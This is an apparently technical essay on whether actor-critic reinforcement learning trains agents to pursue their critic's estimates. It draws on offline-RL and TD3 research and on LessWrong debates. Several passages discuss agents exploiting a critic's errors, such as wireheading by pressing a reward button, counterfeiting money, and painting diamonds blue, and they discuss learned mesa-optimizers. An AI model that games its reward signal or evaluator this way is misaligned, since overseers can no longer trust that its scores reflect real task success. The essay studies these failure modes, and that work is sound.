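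An update can make untried actions more likely. Suppose the robot chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, takes the one with probability 0.5, and scores 1 below the baseline. The update lowers that action's logit (the number from which the network computes its probability) by 0.5 and raises the other two by 0.3 and 0.2, before scaling by the step size. The untried actions' logits rise in proportion to how likely the actions already were, regardless of how good they are. With a normal policy, a success at 0.5 raises the mean and so makes 0.8 more likely too. Both effects come from the shape of the policy, since the update contains no evidence about the untried actions.

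A pathwise update does contain an estimate about untried actions, in the critic's slope. In the worked example, the faulty critic peaks at 2, while the true reward peaks at 1. The actor's mean starts at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the policy draws an action of 2 or more about three times in 100,000. If the critic stays fixed and each update moves the mean by a tenth of the average gradient, without using any reward, the mean goes from 0 to 0.4, 0.72, 0.98 and 1.18. It passes the best action on the fourth update and reaches 1.79 after ten.

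Whether an update can strengthen an untried action depends more on the critic than on the gradient estimator, specifically on whether the critic takes the action as an input. The critics in DDPG and SAC do, so they can score any action in any state. With such a critic, a program can also draw an action from the policy, look up its score without performing it, and make a score-function update. On average, this changes the actor in the same way as following the critic's gradient. PPO's critic takes only the state, so PPO cannot score an action until the actor has taken it and the next state has come back. By this test, the two algorithms Turner names belong together, while DDPG belongs with REPPO's score-function variant, which uses a learned Q.

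### The exploration argument with a critic

In a reply to Christiano, Turner gave a sharper version of his premise about exploration. He imagined an agent that has always received a reward of 1 for raspberries and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent is clever enough, it foresees that eating the blueberry would make it want blueberries, which would mean fewer raspberries. So it never enters the maze, and the expected update toward blueberries is zero. Turner applied this to value-based methods too, since a DQN agent does not update on experiences it hasn't had.

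Another commenter objected that an agent able to foresee the update would also foresee the reward, and that a planning program such as EfficientZero would go straight for the blueberry. That objection concerns agents that plan, but a critic that scores actions creates a gap in Turner's argument even when the actor cannot foresee or plan.

When an agent learns from sampled returns, it can prevent an update by not taking the action. It can't do this in DDPG, which updates the actor on stored states, using the action the actor would now choose in each. An agent that refuses to enter the maze keeps data about the blueberry out of the buffer, but the critic still estimates the value of turning toward the entrance by extrapolating from other berries and other mazes. If the estimated value increases in that direction, each update on those states pushes the actor toward the entrance. The agent can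 prevent this only by staying away from the entrance altogether.

The most serious challenge that critic-trained actors pose to Turner's claim is that their updates can strengthen actions the agent never tried. Christiano's and Finnveden's objections concern which of several well-scoring agents training will favour, whereas this one challenges an assumption Turner relies on twice. His robot leaves the button alone because pressing it was never reinforced, and he sets aside the convergence theorems because real agents won't try everything. Value iteration finds the drug without any agent visiting it, because it uses the rules of the environment. A learned critic doesn't have those rules, but it does something similar, less reliably, by extrapolating values to actions outside the agent's experience.

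Further experience would not correct a critic that predicts high reward for wireheading, because seizing the reward signal really would bring a great deal of reward. Refitting helped in the worked example because the critic's estimate was wrong. If a critic's extrapolation led an actor to press the reward button, the next batch of data would confirm the estimate.

### Why the push is usually weak

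The robot's reach shows how several conditions combine to limit what a critic can do in this way. The action is how far the robot extends its arm. The bin is at 1, the button is at 3, and any reach between them earns nothing. The robot has tried reaches from 0 to 1.3 and received reward only near 1. A critic that fits these data slopes downward beyond 1, so its gradient keeps the arm at the bin. A high estimate at 3 would make no difference, since the update uses only the slope where the actor is now.

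To reach the button, the actor would need a critic that slopes upward all the way from 1 to 3, and it would need to cross that distance before new data arrived, because the first few tries at 1.4 would get no reward and flatten the slope. A critic trained without a single button press also has no particular tendency to assign high values to button presses. If the true reward rose at each small step, the critic would have such a slope, but REINFORCE would climb the same path using ordinary returns. The critic makes a difference only when it slopes upward across a stretch with no reward, toward actions with high reward.

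The actor must also have visited a state, or one the network treats as similar, for an update to change its behavior there, because the program computes the critic's gradient only at states in the buffer. Designers limit the size of updates too. REPPO, for example, caps how far each round moves the policy.

These limits make an accidental path to the reward button improbable in any one environment, but they do not restore Turner's premise that unexplored behaviour gets no reinforcement at all. The clearest evidence of how far critics push actors beyond the behaviour in their data comes from training that allows no fresh data.

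### Learning from a fixed record

In *offline* or *batch* reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed record of past experience and never acts in the environment during training. This is useful in medicine and driving, where trial and error is dangerous. An off-policy algorithm like DDPG already learns from a buffer of past experience, so it ought to be able to learn this way.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, found that it could not. They trained DDPG on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with three kinds of record:

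- every transition from another DDPG agent's million steps of training, with a lot of random noise in its actions for variety
- the buffer of a DDPG agent that was training at the same time, so that both agents learned from identical data
- a million transitions from an expert, which was a DDPG agent that had finished training

In all three tests the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The test with the shared buffer is the most telling, because both agents ran the same algorithm on the same data. They started from different weights, and only one of them got to try out its own choices, yet the offline agent did worse in every trial. With the expert's data, the offline agent failed to learn the task. It soon began to choose actions that the expert never took, because the critic's extrapolated values for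 them were high.

Fujimoto and colleagues named the cause *extrapolation error*, meaning that the critic gives unrealistic values to state-action pairs missing from the data. The estimates need not be too high on average, because an actor that seeks out high estimates will find the ones that are too high. They noted that the same error can help an agent that is free to act, since it leads the agent to try uncertain actions and the results then correct the estimates. An agent trained on a fixed dataset never gets that correction. They also warned that collecting plenty of data does not fully solve the problem, because a network can forget what it learned from earlier data.

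Their remedy, BCQ, trains a second network to generate actions like those in the recorded data, allows small adjustments to them, and picks the one the critic scores highest. BCQ matched or beat the agent that collected the data in every test, though plain imitation did better than BCQ on the expert's data.

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) showed how far a critic's estimates can exceed actual returns. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues trained SAC on expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The trained agent's returns were negative while the critic's estimates were enormous, and more expert data did not help.

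The problem compounds through the critic's training targets, which include its own estimate for the action the actor would take next. If that next action is untried, its error enters the target and spreads to the action before it. Kumar and colleagues bound the total error after round k by the new error in that round plus γ times the largest error from the round before:

ζₖ ≤ δₖ + γ max ζₖ₋₁

With γ = 0.99 and a new error of at most 1 in each round, the bound climbs toward 100.

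Their comparison of data sources supports this explanation. Ordinary off-policy training often did well on data from a policy that acted at random, because such a policy tries every action. It failed on near-optimal data, which are the best material for imitation but contain no mistakes for the critic to learn from. Their own method, BEAR, lets the actor choose freely among actions that have a reasonable chance of appearing in the record. Requiring it to match how often each action appears would be too strict, they argue, because an actor learning from random data would then have to behave randomly. On a million transitions from a half-trained policy, BEAR consistently beat both BCQ and the unrestricted algorithm, TD3.

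The same failure also occurs without an actor that follows the critic's gradient. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested offline learning on Atari games, where the player chooses among discrete moves. The existing algorithms did worse than both the policy that had supplied the data and a DQN agent that could play the games during training, and the strongest algorithms had stable value estimates. DQN has no actor, but it picks the move with the highest estimate, which exposes it to the critic's errors about untried moves.

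In DDPG and SAC, the critic's gradient trains the actor, while the actor's choices feed into the critic's targets. When such a system collapses, we can't tell from any of these experiments how much the critic pulled the actor away from the data and how much the actor's own drift had already corrupted the critic.

### Separating the critic from the actor

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, separated critic training from actor training. They first trained the critic without any actor, using three methods that learn only from recorded actions. They then compared three ways of getting a policy from the finished critic.

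*Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR) imitates the record but gives more weight to actions the critic rates above average. It maximizes the average over the record of

exp( α(Q(s, a) − V(s)) ) log π(a|s)

*DDPG+BC* follows the critic's slope while a second term, behavioural cloning, holds the actor near the record. It maximizes the average of

Q(s, μ(s)) + α log π(a|s)

The third method, SfBC, trains a policy purely by imitation, samples several actions from it, and performs the one the critic scores highest. It uses the critic's scores but not its gradient.

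AWR resembles a score-function update, since it multiplies the gradient of an action's log-probability by one number. Unlike DDPG+BC, it moves the policy's mean to a weighted average of recorded actions, which cannot leave the range they span. Park and colleagues call this range the convex hull of the actions. In the worked example, suppose the record contains the actions −0.5 and 0.5, with rewards −2.25 and −0.25. With α = 1, AWR gives the better action e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the other, and the policy's mean settles at about 0.38. Raising α brings the mean closer to 0.5 but never beyond it. An actor that follows the critic's slope, with no cloning term, goes to 1 if the critic is correct and to 2 if the critic has the error 2a.

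Park and colleagues did 15,488 training runs on eight environments, including walking robots, mazes and robot arms. They varied the amount of data for the critic and for the actor separately, and used eight random seeds and tuned α for each combination. DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 pairings of environment and critic-training method, counting scores within 5 percent of the best as a match. The table gives six of the pairings. Scores are comparable only within a row.

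| Task and critic-training method | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data (IQL) | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data (SARSA) | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Ant in a large maze, any goal (CRL) | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm (IQL) | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Ant in a large maze, single task (IQL) | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Rearranging objects from images (IQL) | 23 | 20 | 14 |

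The last row is the one pairing in which DDPG+BC fell behind AWR. DDPG+BC gained most on the walker and cheetah tasks, where exploratory agents had collected ten million transitions of varied and mostly poor behaviour. On the walker task, AWR's actions clustered around the middle of the range, while DDPG+BC's were more spread out. The critic's gradient had moved the actor toward actions that weighted imitation would not have reached, and those actions earned more actual reward.

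The scores do not isolate the benefit of choosing untried actions, because Park and colleagues give two other reasons for AWR's weakness. A few highly rated transitions can dominate its training, since a weight of e¹⁰ is about 3,000 times a weight of e², and in small datasets this made AWR overfit. AWR's weights are also always positive, so a flexible network can copy every recorded action, good or bad. SfBC is a useful check because it stays close to the recorded actions without using AWR's weights. On the walker task, it closed a little under half of the gap between AWR and DDPG+BC. The rest of the gap is a rough guide to what the critic's slope added, though SfBC's score also depends on how many actions it draws.

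The cloning term in DDPG+BC lets the actor benefit from extrapolation without the collapse seen in 2018 and 2019. In the any-goal maze, Park and colleagues found that performance depended mainly on the actor's data when the cloning term was strong and on the critic's data when it was weak. An intermediate setting, α = 1, performed best throughout. The designer can therefore set how far the actor follows the critic beyond the recorded data. The comparison covers only continuous actions, and Park and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to discrete ones, where a program can choose actions directly from the critic's scores.

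They also tried using the slope after training had ended. In a method they call OPEX, the actor proposes an action and the program nudges it uphill on the frozen critic before the robot performs it:

a ← a + β∇ₐQ(s, a)

This one extra line of code improved results on many of the eight tasks tested. A second variant, which kept updating the actor's weights on the states it met during testing while the critic stayed fixed, also helped. Neither variant used new rewards. The critic's extrapolation was useful even in states that the recorded data might not contain.

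Most of the remaining error came from those unfamiliar states. On six tasks, Park and colleagues let agents trained offline continue training on fresh experience and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many of the tasks, the error on recorded states stayed flat, and only the error on states the agent itself reached went down. Offline training had already taught these actors about as much as it could about the recorded states. Their actions elsewhere depended on how their networks generalized, because no update had used the critic's slope there.

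## Being trained toward the critic's output and pursuing it

An actor's behaviour in states it was not trained on depends on the rule it learned elsewhere. Training through a critic might teach it a set of responses that happen to score well, or a way of working out what would score well, which it could apply to unfamiliar states. Actors of these two kinds could behave identically throughout training, but only the second kind has the critic's output as a goal.

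### Two definitions

An algorithm trains an actor *toward* a quantity if the weight updates push that quantity upward, on average, in the states that training uses. With a critic, one can read this off the formula. DDPG's actor step follows the gradient of

J_Q(θ) = E[ Q_w(s, μ_θ(s)) ]

where the average runs over stored states and the critic's weights w stay fixed during the step. DDPG therefore trains its actor toward the critic's output by construction, whatever goes on inside the actor. It also trains the actor toward anything that rises along with the critic's score. In the worked example with the faulty critic, true reward rose too, until the actor's mean passed 1.

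A policy *pursues* a quantity if it picks actions because of their expected effect on that quantity, and keeps doing so in new situations. We can test for this by changing what an action does to the quantity, letting the policy observe the change, and keeping everything else the same. Suppose the bottom falls out of the tidying robot's bin in view of its camera. A robot that pursues a clean floor will look for somewhere else to put the trash, while one that has only learned to drop trash into bins will keep dropping it through the bin onto the floor.

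Turner's test for a reward optimizer, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, uses a narrower choice, between reward without the task and the task without reward. An agent with a fixed habit of pressing the reward button could count as a reward optimizer on that test and still keep pressing after someone had visibly cut the wire. Such an agent does not pursue reward, because its choice does not depend on the consequences. Pursuit doesn't require a search through possible actions, though, and neither does Turner's definition.

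Systems can be trained toward a quantity without pursuing it. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI alignment, gave the language model GPT-3 as an example. Training strongly optimized GPT-3 to reduce its prediction error, but it doesn't behave as though it wanted a low error. If it could choose its own training text, it would not by default choose the most predictable. This example is weaker than it looks, because a model learning from a fixed body of text cannot affect which text comes next, so no update could have favoured steering toward easy text. The commenter's other example, the human visual cortex, avoids this problem because it learns to reduce its prediction errors and can also influence movement. Yet people do not sit in dark rooms all day, where there would be little to mispredict.

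### The case that the actor learns what the critic rewards

Two other LessWrong commenters argued over critic-trained actors in February 2023. They began by disagreeing about whether an AI's goals must withstand a search for loopholes. One, called the proponent below, held that the agent itself would search for them. The other, a sceptic, saw no reason why a competent agent would do so.

The sceptic and the proponent both accepted that reward is not the agent's target, and that a program which uses tree search to find the action its value function rates highest is optimizing for that value function. The sceptic extended Turner's claim to other agents, writing that "Reward is not the optimization target, and neither is the value function." The proponent was much less sure about the value function.

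To avoid talking past each other, they gave names to specific designs. PolicyGradientBot is one large network that learns from plain rewards through score-function updates. In ActorCriticBot, gradients flow into the actor from a value function, which plays the part of the critic. The proponent saw a "huge gulf" between them, and the argument for it has four steps:

1. The critic's gradient brings far more information into the actor than a bare reward does, so the actor learns from fewer samples.
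2. Part of that information concerns the critic's mistakes.
3. The actor therefore comes to contain many components that bear on how the critic will score a situation.
4. A sufficiently intelligent and flexible actor will use those components in situations it never met in training.

The proponent imagines a critic that overrates blue diamonds. In training, the gradient into the actor is steeper for actions that obtain them. Later the actor enters a new environment that contains a bucket of blue paint, and the proponent thinks the actor might well paint diamonds blue.

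The danger, on this view, is an actor that pursues whatever its critic mistakenly rates highly. The actor need not inspect the critic or tamper with it. The proponent had explained this earlier with an agent that wants a million dollars. If the agent considers deceiving itself by altering its own mind, its present value function gives the predicted future a low score because that future contains no money. But if training had left the value function rating counterfeit bills as highly as real ones, the agent would be satisfied with printing fakes.

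The claim about information is right, but the claim about mistakes attributes to the gradient an effect that comes from the critic. The critic overrates blue diamonds, while plain reward does not. If PolicyGradientBot learned from the same critic's scores, its updates would favour blue diamonds just as strongly on average. The difference that matters for the paint bucket is between learning from rewards and learning from a fallible estimate of them.

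The third step conflates two kinds of component. To match its critic's preferences, an actor needs a component that detects blue and makes reaching for blue stones more likely. The proponent predicts many such circuits, and that prediction follows from the first two steps. A component that estimates how the critic would score any given situation would be much larger. It would have to cover diamonds, paint and what happens when paint is applied to a diamond, and an actor could take the right stone in every training room without it.

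The proponent offers a human parallel for the fourth step. A person who cares about saving lives might decide to help people freeze their heads so that they can one day live on in a computer simulation, even though the experience that formed this concern involved only living bodies and a simulated person has no genes to pass on. This is decent evidence that an intelligent agent can find new means to a goal it learned in a different setting. However, the person's goal is to save lives, and the brain signals that helped form that goal play no part in the plan. By the same reasoning, an actor that paints stones would be pursuing blue diamonds, which its critic happened to overrate.

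### The sceptic's reply

The sceptic held that the critic's outputs optimize the actor, but that the actor does not optimize for those outputs. On this account, an actor weighs the considerations that its current state brings up, which it learned because they led to positive feedback from the environment and the critic. It does not internally estimate how the critic would rate candidate plans and pick the best one. In training, the agent did paid tasks and never reached a state in which it had printed money. The critic therefore never gave feedback on such a state, so the actor never learned to weigh anything specific to counterfeiting, however highly the critic would have rated the fake bills.

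The premise about internal estimates is true of DDPG's architecture, since the actor runs without its critic after training. But the architecture doesn't show whether the actor's weights have come to contain something like an estimate of the critic's output, which is the point in dispute.

The premise about feedback needs correcting, because a critic that scores actions gives feedback on actions the actor hasn't tried in states it has visited. An actor that had stood beside a printing press in training could have received the critic's estimate of using the press, even if it never used it. The premise holds for states unlike anything in training.

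Even then, this argument handles counterfeiting better than it handles the paint. The training data included blue diamonds, and the actor received feedback on them many times, so only the use of paint to get one is new. On the sceptic's own account, an actor can still give weight to blueness in new rooms. The remaining disagreement is whether the actor would work out that paint makes diamonds blue and act on it.

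The sceptic also argued that an agent would choose counterfeiting only if its planner knew enough about fake money to make some but its value function could not distinguish fake money from real. That would be odd, since both parts use the same features and adapt as the agent learns more about the world. The proponent replied that a value function only has to return a large or a small number, while a planner can work out things it has never encountered, just as Nikola Tesla could design a three-phase motor before he had seen one because he understood electromagnetism. The proponent added that a plan to counterfeit money resembles a plan to open a printing shop. The sceptic accepted that a smart agent could think of the plan but denied that it would particularly want to carry it out.

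The sceptic's point is strongest when the actor and critic learn from the same observations, as they do in DDPG. It is weaker when the critic makes a systematic mistake. For example, a critic that overrates everything blue can detect that a stone has been painted blue and still overrate it.

The proponent also described how training might build a general habit of looking for the critic's mistakes. Suppose the agent stumbles on a mistake about every 100 steps, and human labels take about 50 steps to correct the value function. Until then, updates strengthen whatever led the agent to try something strange. The labels then correct the value function without weakening the habit. The sceptic answered that the habit of making diamonds gains strength throughout, so a habit with no net gain loses influence.

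An actor that learns through its critic's slope gives a better answer. Once the critic's estimate for a bad action falls, the critic's slope pushes the actor away from that action, as it did after refitting in the worked example. The actor therefore receives negative feedback, but only about that action. A tendency could still persist by finding a new mistake each time, so the proponent's mechanism is possible but needs a steady supply of mistakes.

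Another thought experiment from the exchange separates exploiting an evaluator from pursuing its score. The sceptic imagined a program that generates pictures of faces and a classifier with blind spots that scores how much a picture looks like a face. If someone generates 10,000 pictures and keeps the five with the highest scores, those five will still be faces, because the generator hardly ever produces anything else. The proponent agreed, but expected the generator to learn to exploit the classifier's flaws if it were trained on the scores, with gradients flowing back through the classifier.

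The image generator turns random noise into pictures without forming expectations about their scores. Its outputs could exploit the classifier thoroughly without the generator pursuing a high score. A critic-trained actor could exploit its critic's errors in the same way.

### When the optimizing happens

The phrase "optimized by but not optimizing for" has a more precise counterpart in a distinction that Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, took from statistics. A *direct* optimizer works out the best response when it meets a situation. Tree search is the standard case. An *amortised* optimizer learns a mapping from situations to responses in advance and then only has to apply it. The learning is expensive, but the cost spreads over all the later uses. For an actor and a critic, the two look like this:

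Direct: a = argmaxₐ Q_w(s, a), computed afresh in each state s

Amortised: a = μ_θ*(s), where θ* = argmax_θ E[ Q_w(s, μ_θ(s)) ], computed once during training

The same critic appears in both lines, but only the direct optimizer uses it when acting. DDPG's actor on its own is an amortised optimizer. An agent that uses its critic while acting is at least partly a direct optimizer, and the sceptic and the proponent did not disagree about such agents.

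Millidge classes all model-free reinforcement learning, including policy gradients and Q-learning, as amortised optimization, and concludes that these agents "repeat and generalize behaviours" that brought reward in the past. He thinks reward is the target for direct optimizers. His description of amortised agents needs a small change for critic-trained actors, because they also generalize from untried behaviour that the critic rated highly.

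A direct optimizer of the critic's output clearly pursues that output, because it recalculates the best action whenever the situation changes. An amortised actor may or may not pursue it, because its learned mapping could follow the consequences of actions closely, even in unfamiliar states, or could fail to adjust when, for example, the bin has no bottom.

The 2026 essay *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* makes a similar distinction. Something may be very good at achieving an outcome because its behaviour follows from predictions about how to achieve it, or because some process selected the behaviour for achieving it. The essay classes tree search at Connect Four as predictive and gradient descent on Atari games as selective, and it cites Turner's claim as an instance of the confusion between them. It argues that selection can produce things that reliably reach an outcome without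 intending it.

A reader of the essay objected that gradient descent is not really selection, because it has no population of variants and no culling. Another answered that evolution and gradient descent both move by small local steps with little or no foresight. The objection has some force for critic-trained actors, because the critic's slope moves the actor straight toward a better-scoring action, without a better variant having to appear first. The foresight in this kind of training is in the critic. The essay's example of dog breeding, which it classes as a mixture, fits this case well. A breeder predicts which puppies will herd sheep and breeds from those. The dog's skill depends heavily on the breeder's predictions, but the dog may know nothing of them.

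Neither distinction rules out that the actor learns to predict and plan for itself. Millidge raises this possibility in a postscript, where he calls it a *mesa-optimizer*, an optimizer that training creates inside the network being trained. For some problems, the best mapping from situations to answers may carry out a search. He mentions evidence that language models can solve new linear regression problems from examples in their input, perhaps by running something like gradient descent internally. He expects powerful mesa-optimizers to be hard to build into a network that computes its output in a fixed number of steps and cannot branch or repeat, though he is uncertain. He notes that a network that can write notes for its later steps partly avoids this limit.

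Commenters thought he was too confident about what a direct optimizer requires, since nobody knows how much search a feed-forward network can do. One complained, fairly, that he had left the main danger to a postscript. If training can produce a planner, then the label "amortised" describes how the actor was produced but not what it does. The small feed-forward actors common in simulated robotics are unlikely to do elaborate planning, but we can't conclude the same about larger networks from the type of algorithm that trained them.

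### An actor trained to minimal loss

The proponent's most general argument is that an actor-critic agent approximates the action with the highest critic score, so that if training could bring its loss to the minimum, the agent would simply *be* the one that always takes that action. The proponent called this agent ArgMaxBot. The loss is the negative of the critic's average score:

L(θ) = −E[ Q_w(s, μ_θ(s)) ]

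If the actor's network can represent any function and the critic stays fixed, the loss is minimized exactly when μ_θ(s) = argmaxₐ Q_w(s, a) in every state that training covers, except states too rare to affect the average. The argument is correct for the states that training covers.

Real actors do not fully maximise the critic's output. Gradient ascent can leave the actor at a local maximum, as when the robot's arm stays at the bin however highly the critic rates the button. The critic also keeps changing, and SAC's entropy bonus rewards the actor for spreading its choices. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piche and colleagues, 2021) treats the policy networks of algorithms like SAC as amortised optimisers and points out that mapping states directly to actions can yield suboptimal policies and restricts the range of distributions the policy can express. These shortfalls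 limit how well the actor does by the critic's standard, but they are not evidence about whether it pursues the critic's output, since a clumsy planner also falls short of the best action.

Even if the actor minimises its loss perfectly, the loss leaves two things undetermined. One is why the actor takes the actions it does. Suppose each training room contains several stones, and the critic rates blue diamonds at 1.5, white diamonds at 1 and clear glass at 0. Every diamond actually earns a reward of 1. The actor ends up always taking the highest-rated stone, and at least three rules would produce that behaviour. Those rules lead to different actions in a room that holds one white diamond and a bucket of blue paint.

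| Rule inside the actor | In every training room | In the room with the paint |
|---|---|---|
| Take a diamond, and a blue one if possible | Takes the highest-rated stone | Takes the white diamond |
| Give 2 points for blue and 1 for diamond, and take the object with most points | Takes the highest-rated stone | Takes the bucket |
| Predict the result of each action and choose the result the critic would rate highest | Takes the highest-rated stone | Paints the diamond and takes it |

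All three actors have the same minimal loss. The actor that takes the bucket has learned an exaggerated form of the critic's error about blue, but it does not pursue the critic's output. Only the actor that predicts results behaves as the proponent feared. An observer who saw it paint the stone still could not tell whether it was pursuing a high score from the critic or blue diamonds, because the two coincide in that room.

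The loss also leaves open what happens in new states, even when nobody cares about the reasons. Suppose the state is a single number s, training covers only values from 0 to 1, and the critic is Q(s, a) = −(a − s)², so the best action is always a = s. The actor is a tiny network with one adjustable weight c:

μ(s) = max(0, s) − c · max(0, s − 1)

For any s between 0 and 1, the second term is zero, so the actor outputs s and the loss is at its minimum whatever c is. The gradient with respect to c is exactly zero in every training state, so further training through the critic will not change c. At s = 3, an actor with c = 0 outputs 3, which the critic rates at 0, the maximum. With c = 1, the output is 1 and the rating is −4. With c = 3, the output is −3 and the rating is −36.

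Designers often add a penalty that shrinks weights, which would bring c to 0 and make the actor match the action the critic scores highest at s = 3, but only by coincidence. The critic −(a − min(s, 1))² has the same values as the original throughout the training range, but its highest-scoring action at s = 3 is 1, so the actor with c = 1 would match it instead. If the critic also learned only from states between 0 and 1, the action it scores highest at s = 3 depends on how its network happens to extrapolate.

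Millidge argues that with unlimited compute, a direct optimizer would find the best solution to each problem, while an amortised one would find the best statistical summary of the solutions in its training data and would stay close to behaviour already found there. His account of the amortised optimizer fits imitation better than training through a critic. A commenter on his essay argued that in reinforcement learning, people would use extra compute mostly to gather more experience. With enough experience, the commenter said, the data would include the unwanted solutions that a direct optimizer would find, and the amortised agent would learn to produce them.

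As that comment points out, the limiting argument needs training to cover every possible state, including those with paint buckets. The actor would then take the action the critic scores highest in every state. A complete table of the best move in each chess position plays to win from any position without calculating anything, and no experiment on its moves could distinguish it from a perfect planner. An actor with full coverage would pass the test for pursuit in the same way. But it would be pursuing the scores of the critic as it was when training ended. If engineers later retrained the critic to score red stones higher and left the actor alone, the actor would go on choosing blue ones.

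No agent acting in the open world gets training data that covers every possible situation. With partial coverage, each new kind of situation in training eliminates some of the rules that fitted the earlier ones.

### Which parts are matters of fact

An actor trained by the critic's gradient need not have the critic's output as its goal, because that output can rise throughout training while the policy tracks something else, as happens with the three stone-takers. An actor that never consults its critic can still pursue what the critic rates highly, because it can learn its own way of predicting those ratings. Both points follow from the definitions alone, whether the update is score-function or pathwise.

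How likely training is to produce a predictor depends on the tasks. A reader of *Optimisation* suggested that selection produces agents that predict when the environment is so complicated, and varies so much from place to place, that instilling prediction is the easiest way to do well. In the stones example, if training rooms sometimes held paint that sticks, sometimes paint that runs off, and sometimes a blue lamp that makes a white diamond look blue until someone carries it away, neither fixed rule about colours would keep the loss at its minimum. The actor would need something close to a forecast of each action's results. A critic-trained actor in a narrow environment is therefore weak evidence about one with long and varied training, and the paint-bucket prediction could fail for a simulated robot but hold for a more capable agent.

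To test a particular actor, an experimenter would have to separate the critic's rating from the usual cues for it. In the paint room, the direct way to do this is to change the paint. If the actor paints diamonds when the paint sticks but not when it can see that the paint runs off, it is acting on what painting would achieve. If it paints in both cases, it has learned to paint regardless of the result. The test requires an actor that has picked up its critic's error about blue, and whether actors reliably pick up such errors is also a question for experiment.

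## Whether actors absorb the critic's errors

The paint test works only on an actor that has picked up its critic's error about blue. The actor could do this by shifting toward actions that the critic overrates, or by coming to compute something like the critic's estimate inside its network. Researchers have measured the shift in behaviour for years because it ruins training runs. There is much less evidence about what actors compute internally.

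### Overrated actions while rewards keep arriving

The highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, even when the errors average to zero. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the critic's error on each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. DQN has this problem because it takes the maximum over all actions. An actor that follows the critic's gradient never compares all the actions, so it was less obvious that it would have the same problem.

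Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, the paper that introduced TD3, proved that it does, given small steps and one assumption. Take two copies of an actor. One makes a small step along the critic's slope, and the other makes a step of the same size along the slope of the true value. With Q̂ for the critic's average estimate and Q for the true average value,

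Q̂(critic's step) ≥ Q̂(true step) ≥ Q(true step) ≥ Q(critic's step)

The outer two inequalities hold because each copy follows the steepest ascent of its own function. The middle one is the assumption that the critic does not underestimate the copy that took the true step. Together, they imply that the critic overestimates the actor that followed it. The faulty critic in the worked example was likewise right on average about the starting actor but overestimated the one it had trained.

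To test whether the critic overestimates value in practice, Fujimoto and his co-authors trained DDPG for a million steps on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d. At intervals, they averaged the critic's estimate over 10,000 states and compared it with the discounted return that the current actor earned over 1,000 episodes, starting from states in the replay buffer. The estimate was clearly too high on both robots. They plot the gap but don't give a number for it.

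Their remedy is to train two critics and use the smaller of the two estimates in the training target:

y = r + γ min( Q′₁(s′, a′), Q′₂(s′, a′) )

In the example with two worthless actions, a second critic with independent errors would also estimate +1 for the chosen action only half the time. The smaller of the two estimates is then +1 with probability 3/8 and −1 with probability 5/8, which averages −0.25. Using the smaller estimate thus replaces an overestimate with a milder underestimate. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer that error because the actor avoids underrated actions, so the mistake does not spread through later updates. Their two critics are not really independent, since both learn from the same buffer and targets, but the measured overestimation still fell a great deal.

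They also tested the finished algorithm with only that rule removed. The table gives average returns over ten runs after a million steps.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 without the smaller-of-two rule |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |

Three of the robots lost between 43 and 80 percent of their return. HalfCheetah lost none, so a critic's overestimates don't always reduce its actor's return.

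Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the actor's part. On Hopper, Fujimoto and colleagues made the slowly updated copies of DDPG's networks update faster or removed the delay. With a fixed actor, the critic's estimates grew more volatile but settled at about the same values. When the actor kept learning from the critic, the estimates diverged. The critic's errors made the estimates diverge only when the actor moved toward those errors and fed its new actions back into the targets.

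All of these agents collected fresh rewards throughout training, unlike the offline agents that collapsed on fixed datasets. Fresh data correct the critic's estimates for states and actions the agent has already visited, but by then the actor's policy has changed.

### How far the problem persists

The problem persisted after TD3's safeguards became standard. In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) trained a TD3 agent, with two critics and a network design meant to prevent divergence, to make a simulated dog walk, one of the hardest tasks in its benchmark. They held back 5 percent of the agent's transitions and measured the critic's error on them. They then reset the simulator to each held-back state, let the current actor choose an action, and measured the error on the resulting transition. The critic's error was larger on the held-back data than on its training data, and larger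 still on the actor's own choices. The overestimates grew when the agent made 8 or 16 updates per step of experience instead of one. New data kept them from diverging, but severe early overestimation took a long time to fade.

Voelcker and colleagues describe the actor as carrying out a "quasi adversarial search" for overestimated values, and their remedy supports that description. They trained a model of the environment and replaced 5 percent of each batch with the model's predictions of the outcomes of the current actor's actions. This removed both the extra error on the actor's choices and the early overestimation. When they filled the same 5 percent with random actions, performance fell nearly to its level without the model. So the critic specifically lacked data about the actions the actor was moving to.

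The largest gaps on record between a critic's estimates and the actor's actual returns come from a setup where the actor's choices rarely reach the environment. TD-MPC2 trains an actor through its critic, as SAC does, but a planner that searches over short action sequences in a learned model chooses the robot's actions. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compared the critic's estimates with the average return over 100 episodes in which the actor, not the planner, was in control.

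| Task | Action dimensions | Error in the value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

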